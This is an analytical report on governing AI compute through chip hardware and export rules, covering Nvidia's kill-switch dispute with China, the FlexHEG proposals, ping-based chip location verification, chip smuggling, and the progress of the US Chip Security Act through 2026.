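The trust problem became public on 31 July 2025, when China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked the company to explain the risks and provide supporting documents.

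The regulator cited American sources for its suspicions, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had reportedly said Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was mature. These statements suggested such features were possible but were not evidence that the H20 had them.

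By the next day, Nvidia had denied that its products contained backdoors for remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). On 12 August, Bloomberg Government reported that Beijing had urged local companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national-security work (*China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). The Trump administration had recently reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China.

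China also wants its own chip industry to grow, so fear of a kill switch may not have been the main reason for this advice. Still, the episode supports the objection about trust, because public discussion of possible controls was enough for a regulator to challenge a supplier that denied that its chips had any. A chip with a real off-switch under foreign control would presumably be much harder to sell.

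### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia set out its objections at length in early August, in a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official. Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the post was also meant for US policymakers, who were considering tracking requirements.

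In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers" because it creates a single point of failure, while good security uses several layers of protection so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. Nvidia adds that such controls would damage trust in American technology, and lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its chips.

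Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted users' communications but let the government read them using stored keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and according to Nvidia, the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

Nvidia rejects the comparison between kill switches and phone features such as remote wiping, because those features are optional and the user controls them. It compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It prefers monitoring and repair software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

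Some of these arguments apply only to secret backdoors, and a published licence requirement would not be one. A rule limited to data-centre AI chips would also probably exempt most medical scanners. But the comparison with the parking brake still applies, because the buyer would know about the remote control but be unable to remove it.

The argument about a single point of failure is also sound, though Nvidia's chips already rely on firmware keys that the company holds. Someone who stole those keys would still have to get new firmware onto the chips. With expiring licences, an attacker who disabled the licensing authority could eventually stop chips worldwide without touching them. Longer licences would leave more time to restore the authority, but would also let misuse continue for longer.

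Hardware controls might also attract unusually capable attackers. Rohlf (2024) likens the controls to the digital locks that restrict copying of films and games, and expects adversaries to invest far more in defeating them than anyone spends on unlocking iPhones. He assumes states would try to obtain the source code and break into the devices of the engineers who write it. A quorum would help protect the signing keys, but it wouldn't prevent the parties from signing code with a flaw that none of them had noticed.

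Nvidia has since offered to cooperate more closely with the US government against smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said no company could solve the problem alone and promised to share information with the government. At the hearing, which concerned export controls, senators from both parties questioned him about chips reaching China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

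The written statement doesn't mention kill switches, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the 2025 objections. Nvidia may be more flexible about tracking. A congressman cited in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) said the company had privately called it feasible. Agreeing to report a chip's location would be a much smaller concession than letting someone else turn the chip off.

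### FlexHEG's replies

FlexHEG's designers anticipated most of these objections. Their replies are largely designs on paper, as the table shows.

| Objection | Main reply | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Open-source design, with no reports unless the owner agrees | Some open-source security components, but no complete FlexHEG system |
| Leverage over buyers | Shared keys and a permanent fallback rule | Design on paper |
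| Loss of trust in exports | Joint or duplicate designs and shared oversight of factories | Design on paper |
| New target for attackers | A simple, public processor design, with regular security updates | Early prototypes, but no published test of the full system |

Petrie and colleagues say that FlexHEG would never involve "phoning home" without the owner's permission and review. Regulators would send the chip little except firmware updates, which the owner could compile from public source code. Aarne and Petrie add that owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand.

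These safeguards protect against secret spying better than against open coercion. If a government required a report before renewing a licence, an owner who refused would lose the use of the chips. Petrie and colleagues also argue that governments could already achieve similar control by selling powerful chips only to licensed cloud companies and making those companies monitor their customers. That is true, but it is only a reason to prefer FlexHEG to a cruder form of control, so it won't persuade anyone who opposes both.

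Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think governments could adapt existing open-source components, such as OpenTitan, but that the most suspicious governments might insist on designing a new system together and justifying every choice. The physical enclosure would need particular care because it is harder to verify than code.

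If rival blocs couldn't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor built to the same specification. The chip would lock down if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to control the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might increase the overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent. The blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, and the proposed solution is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

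The factories would need oversight too. Representatives of each bloc would watch production, and independent laboratories would examine a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised and the laboratories examined one in every 1,000 produced, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one compromised device, though they would still have to recognise what was wrong with it.

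### The right to fall back

Compulsory updates could force owners to accept ever stricter rules. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest giving owners a permanent right to return any chip to FlexHEG's baseline ruleset, whatever the approvers later decide. That ruleset would limit only the size of the chip's cluster.

The rule would cap the chips' combined speed. It would also limit the data entering or leaving the cluster, perhaps as an average over several days, so that owners could load data quickly at the start of a job and remove the results at the end. It could also allow fast backups that only the same cluster could decrypt.

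Owners would therefore still be able to use their hardware in a limited way if a quorum passed an oppressive rule or failed to agree on an update. But a leading AI developer couldn't do its main work on a small cluster. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any arrangement that could exclude them from advanced AI research indefinitely.

A permanent right would also be hard to correct. Methods for training across scattered clusters are improving, so a size limit that seems safe today might later allow dangerous training runs. The approvers couldn't lower the limit without breaking the promise that made the scheme acceptable.

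Aarne and Petrie also think a fallback rule would be very hard to implement in early versions of FlexHEG, though designers might add it later. The first chips could therefore have forced updates without the main protection against their misuse. Until a fallback works, it would be safer to avoid forced updates. One way to do this is a "ratchet", which only allows rules to become more permissive, but regulators then couldn't tighten the rules in response to new dangers.

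### Agreements between governments

Governments that shared the keys would also have to agree on how to use them. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, governments use FlexHEG to prove that they are following agreed limits, but the chips don't enforce those limits. If one government stops providing proof, the others can retaliate, for example by abandoning the limits themselves. In the second, the chips enforce shared rules that no government can change alone. A government that wanted to leave would have to build up a stock of chips without the controls, which would give the others time to respond.

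Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on built-in rules, even though built-in rules sound stronger. A government might secretly learn to unlock its chips and then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving its rivals bound by limits that it could ignore. With verification alone, the rivals could drop the limits as soon as they detected the violation. Verification would lose this advantage if a few hours of unrestricted computing could give one side a decisive lead, but they don't currently consider that plausible.

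A simple model of whether two rival blocs would keep to an agreement assumes that winning an AI race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as preserving the present balance of power, and that whoever breaks the agreement first has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. On these assumptions, even a 10 per cent perceived chance of a catastrophe during the race could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

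A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the present balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, the expected value of breaking the agreement is:

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − chance of catastrophe)

This is less than 1 if the chance of catastrophe is above 11 per cent. But if winning were worth twice as much as the present balance, the chance would have to be above 33 per cent. The conclusion depends heavily on how much leaders want to win and whether they believe the race is dangerous. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is simplistic.

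Another option is a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable many of the other's AI chips by withholding licences. A bloc that was falling behind could use this power to negotiate for slower development or a share of the technology. Foreign buyers worry about the same kind of leverage, but under a mutual veto both sides would have it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* more ambitiously proposes a worldwide "pause button" for training runs above a set size. The proposal combines hardware limits with a register of chips and their users, export controls and limits on chip production. According to the paper, the system would probably collapse if any one of its technical, tracking or legal parts were missing.

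The paper also distinguishes between setting rules, enforcing them and checking compliance, using taxation as an analogy. A tax code sets the rates, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for evasion. It cites precedents including the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. It doesn't assume that the necessary political will or technology already exists.

A pause button would have to work quickly in an emergency, which is difficult if every approver must sign a new rule. Expiring licences avoid that delay because training stops unless enough governments agree to continue. If all five governments in the earlier example had to renew the licences, any one of them could impose a worldwide pause. If one signature were enough, a pause would require all five to refuse. Requiring three signatures would be a compromise, but three governments could then stop training in the other two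 countries indefinitely.

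## Location checks and chip-security legislation

The US Congress is close to requiring a way to check which country an exported AI chip is in. This is much simpler than a shared mechanism for pausing training, which governments are nowhere near agreeing on. Location verification doesn't restrict training by itself, but it uses some of the same parts as a training limit, including secret keys inside the chip and signed replies.

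### Where a chip is and what it computes

Export officials may want to know where a chip is, who is using it, or what they are using it for. The IAPS think-tank report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats these as separate problems that need separate checks. Training limits mostly concern what a chip is used for, which a location check cannot detect. If a chip is in Singapore, the result is the same whether it is idle, forecasting the weather or training a prohibited model.

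A location check restricts training only if failing it has consequences. The US Commerce Department could refuse to license more exports to a buyer whose chips had gone missing. Alternatively, the chip could stop working outside a permitted area, which is called geofencing. A geofenced chip would in effect have a permission to operate that expires and can be renewed only inside that area.

A location check would reveal the theft fairly quickly if the 30,000 stolen chips stopped responding from their registered site, but the thief could keep training. The company with 100,000 chips would pass every check while exceeding its permit. The thirty scattered sites would also pass if they were all in permitted countries, although a central record of chips and owners might help an investigator connect them.

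### Measuring distance by delay

In the delay-based method, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip, and the random number shows that nobody prepared the reply in advance. The server also measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light,

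greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company has registered a chip in Singapore, and a landmark server there messages the chip and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 600 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A reply from Hainan would take over 13 milliseconds at the speed of light, and at least 20 milliseconds through optical fibre, where signals travel about a third slower.

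A slow reply is much less informative. Congested networks add delay, and each millisecond the chip spends on signing adds 150 km to the possible distance. If the Singapore chip had taken 20 milliseconds to answer, it could have been anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, which includes much of southern China. The regulator would then have to repeat the test, try servers in other places or send an inspector. The method therefore works well for confirming that a chip is where it should be, but it can't prove that a chip is in China.

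IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) found this method the most promising option. The method is less precise than GPS but harder to spoof, and it is precise enough to be useful for export controls. A software-only version looked feasible soon, and IAPS estimated that it would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its secret key. A valid signature would then no longer prove which device had replied. They suggest recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests, and a regulator would have to distinguish millions of chips.

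### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It compares ways of locating chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It favors delay-based checks, which it calls ping-based, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It finds this combination more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail in their chips.

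CSET concluded that the system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", which sounds more expensive than the IAPS estimate. This may be partly because CSET's scheme adds inspections and central reporting. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET found ping-based checks more cost-effective than inspections and recommended only small numbers of inspections alongside them. Pings also become cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grows, because every inspection needs people on site.

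Much of the difficulty is administrative. Chips may be resold many times, so CSET wants one body to keep track of where each chip should be. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (the Commerce Department's export-control agency), the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would have an independent operator run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. It would also let companies try different methods before the bureau made any of them compulsory.

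*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026), citing an account in Tech Times, reports that CSET expects location checks to be accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not always from Malaysia, which is across a narrow strait. It is also too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. According to the same account, an opponent with enough money and skill might be able to fake a chip's location.

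CSET still expects the checks to help by giving investigators leads and raising smugglers' costs, but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. Leads are useful only if someone has time to follow them up, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as so short of resources that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible. Automatic checks would help the bureau decide where to look, but could also produce more alarms than it could investigate.

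### The evidence of smuggling

CSET calls the diversion of restricted chips to China "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, traced several active routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examined the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny.

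The report that most directly links chip smuggling to large training runs came from Reuters in February 2026. According to Reuters, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from sale to China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites the Reuters report in support of the Chip Security Act.

US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, took part in smuggling, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

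American officials have secretly put location trackers in chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such trackers can help with particular investigations, but they aren't a practical way to follow millions of chips for years after delivery. In a study of smuggling, CNAS (2025) recommended location software that would let owners prove their chips were not in China. It also recommended that companies notify the government when controlled chips were exported or changed owners.

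### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

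By July 2025, the drafters had widened the choice of methods. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed ping-based checks, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from American-based companies that kept continuous control of their chips. It also allowed the Commerce Department to accept other mechanisms.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised bill's main provisions and compares its deadlines with the original ones. Rehman has no legal training and supports faster action, but the quoted passages are clear enough to show how much weaker the bill had become.

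| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

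Under the March text, the mechanisms must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only as far as practicable with techniques feasible at the time. They can be software, firmware, hardware or physical measures such as audits. The Commerce Department could therefore comply without requiring any change to the chips. A company would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, but it would first have a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

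Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, as inspectors would want if they suspected an owner of cheating. The bill also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to. That record might be the most useful part of the bill for later training limits, since almost every method of inspecting or licensing chips depends on knowing who has them.

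Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026, Huizenga drafted a House amendment that began with a study of ways to detect whether anyone had illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July, senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Beijing condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

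The two related bills would control sales rather than track chips. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line. If it slowed Chinese chip production, it would also slow growth in the supply of chips that American hardware controls can't reach.

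The last obstacle within Congress was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted Politico's report that he had signalled his support for the first time. The House's final defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. The Business Times reported the next day that it included all three chip bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was therefore close to becoming law, but its final deadlines may differ from those in the March text.

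### What the bill says about disabling chips

The bill's supporters have tried to keep it out of the dispute over kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability or function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The bill's clause on what the act doesn't require rules out using the act to impose any of the four training controls, because a limit on connections, a block on unapproved code, a FLOP cap and an expiring licence would all hinder what a chip can do. The clause would not stop a manufacturer from adding an off-switch voluntarily, or a later law from requiring one, so CAIS Action Fund's statement that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms seems too strong.

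With geofencing excluded as well, officials would have to enforce the location rules outside the chip, by prosecuting smugglers or refusing further exports.

### Industry objections and Nvidia's tracking software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features could make American chips and the systems that use them less secure. CSIS questions whether technical controls can replace well-resourced enforcement agencies, and whether foreign buyers would still trust American products.

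The claim of infeasibility has weakened over time. In November, MIT Technology Review published an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill. According to Newsroom America's summary, Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't answer the magazine's request for comment. Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, so his account alone wouldn't settle the matter.

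On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. Customers would use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

The software began as a management tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes a free service, also available as open source, that displays a customer's chips around the world, monitors their health and cryptographically checks their integrity. It assesses location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

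Its coverage is still small. Even if each of the 100,000 chips were as powerful as four H100s, they would make up less than 1 per cent of the 44 million H100-equivalents estimated for July. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100s. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or what will happen to providers that refuse.

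Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that location checks are technically possible on recent chips whose owners cooperate. The association's complaint that the checks are untested is still partly valid for smugglers, who wouldn't volunteer to install the software.

### Chips that stay put and rent abroad

A Chinese company that can rent chips in another country doesn't need to smuggle them. The rented chips would pass their location checks because they would not have moved.

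On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule limiting the computing power that overseas data centres can supply to companies based in China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Huang. According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, the data centres need a US licence to supply these companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

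US export rules score a chip by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the rate in the worked example, 760 chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. Without a licence, it is therefore hard to rent enough computing power from one data centre for a very large training run. The rule relies on the provider knowing its customers, and nothing in the chip enforces it.

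Nvidia says it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide. It has also begun asking neoclouds for lists of their customers before allocating chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal cites. These customer checks may matter as much as location software for controlling who trains large models, but a customer could still rent under another company's name.

### Easier exports for more secure chips

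Chip makers have little commercial reason to add security features that mainly help governments. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes encouraging them by easing export rules for chips with stronger protections. American companies would keep their foreign customers, and the government would get better security without extra spending. In its 2023 consultation, the Commerce Department similarly suggested easing the rules in return for limits on how many chips could work together.

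The proposal's main precedent is a US authorisation for foreign data centres that required applicants to verify, by delay-based checks or other permitted methods, that chips had stayed in the approved country. But the same rules let companies in many countries buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. That many chips would cost about $42.5 million and, at the rate used earlier, would perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 170 days. The Trump administration abandoned the rules in May 2025, before there was much chance to see whether the incentive worked.

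Manufacturers have an incentive to add a security feature only if the government forbids the chip without it and allows the chip with it, and customers still want to buy the chip. American policy on China in 2026 has tended not to meet all three conditions. Washington decided to allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, though officials still approve them case by case. A manufacturer gains little by adding a control to a chip it can already sell. A ban on all Blackwell sales, such as the AI Overwatch Act would impose, also removes the incentive, because a more secure Blackwell would be banned too.

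Chinese demand is also uncertain. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term but did not appear to be slowing China's effort to replace American chips. According to Faisal, by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. After Beijing's complaints about the H20, a chip with an added American control would probably be even harder to sell there.

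The exchange looks more promising in other countries. The November rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules were delaying honest customers. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped them get approval. One reseller's statement isn't much evidence, but it describes the bargain that the proposal relies on. Location software would be a small concession for such buyers, but they might be less willing to accept a cap on their training runs.

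### Limits on training in current law and products

No law in force appears to require AI chips to limit training, and no manufacturer appears to sell chips that do. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties on developers, and the Chip Security Act would require only ways to detect diversion. Fleet Intelligence and Nvidia's confidential computing can supply evidence about chips, but neither limits training.

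The closest products have been chips that Nvidia weakened to meet export rules, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. Slower links between chips made large training runs less efficient, but the chips did not cap cluster size or total computation.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would go further by introducing a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. This would be much more like the expiring permissions in Petrie's designs, and it would revive the argument over kill switches that the Chip Security Act's drafters tried to avoid.
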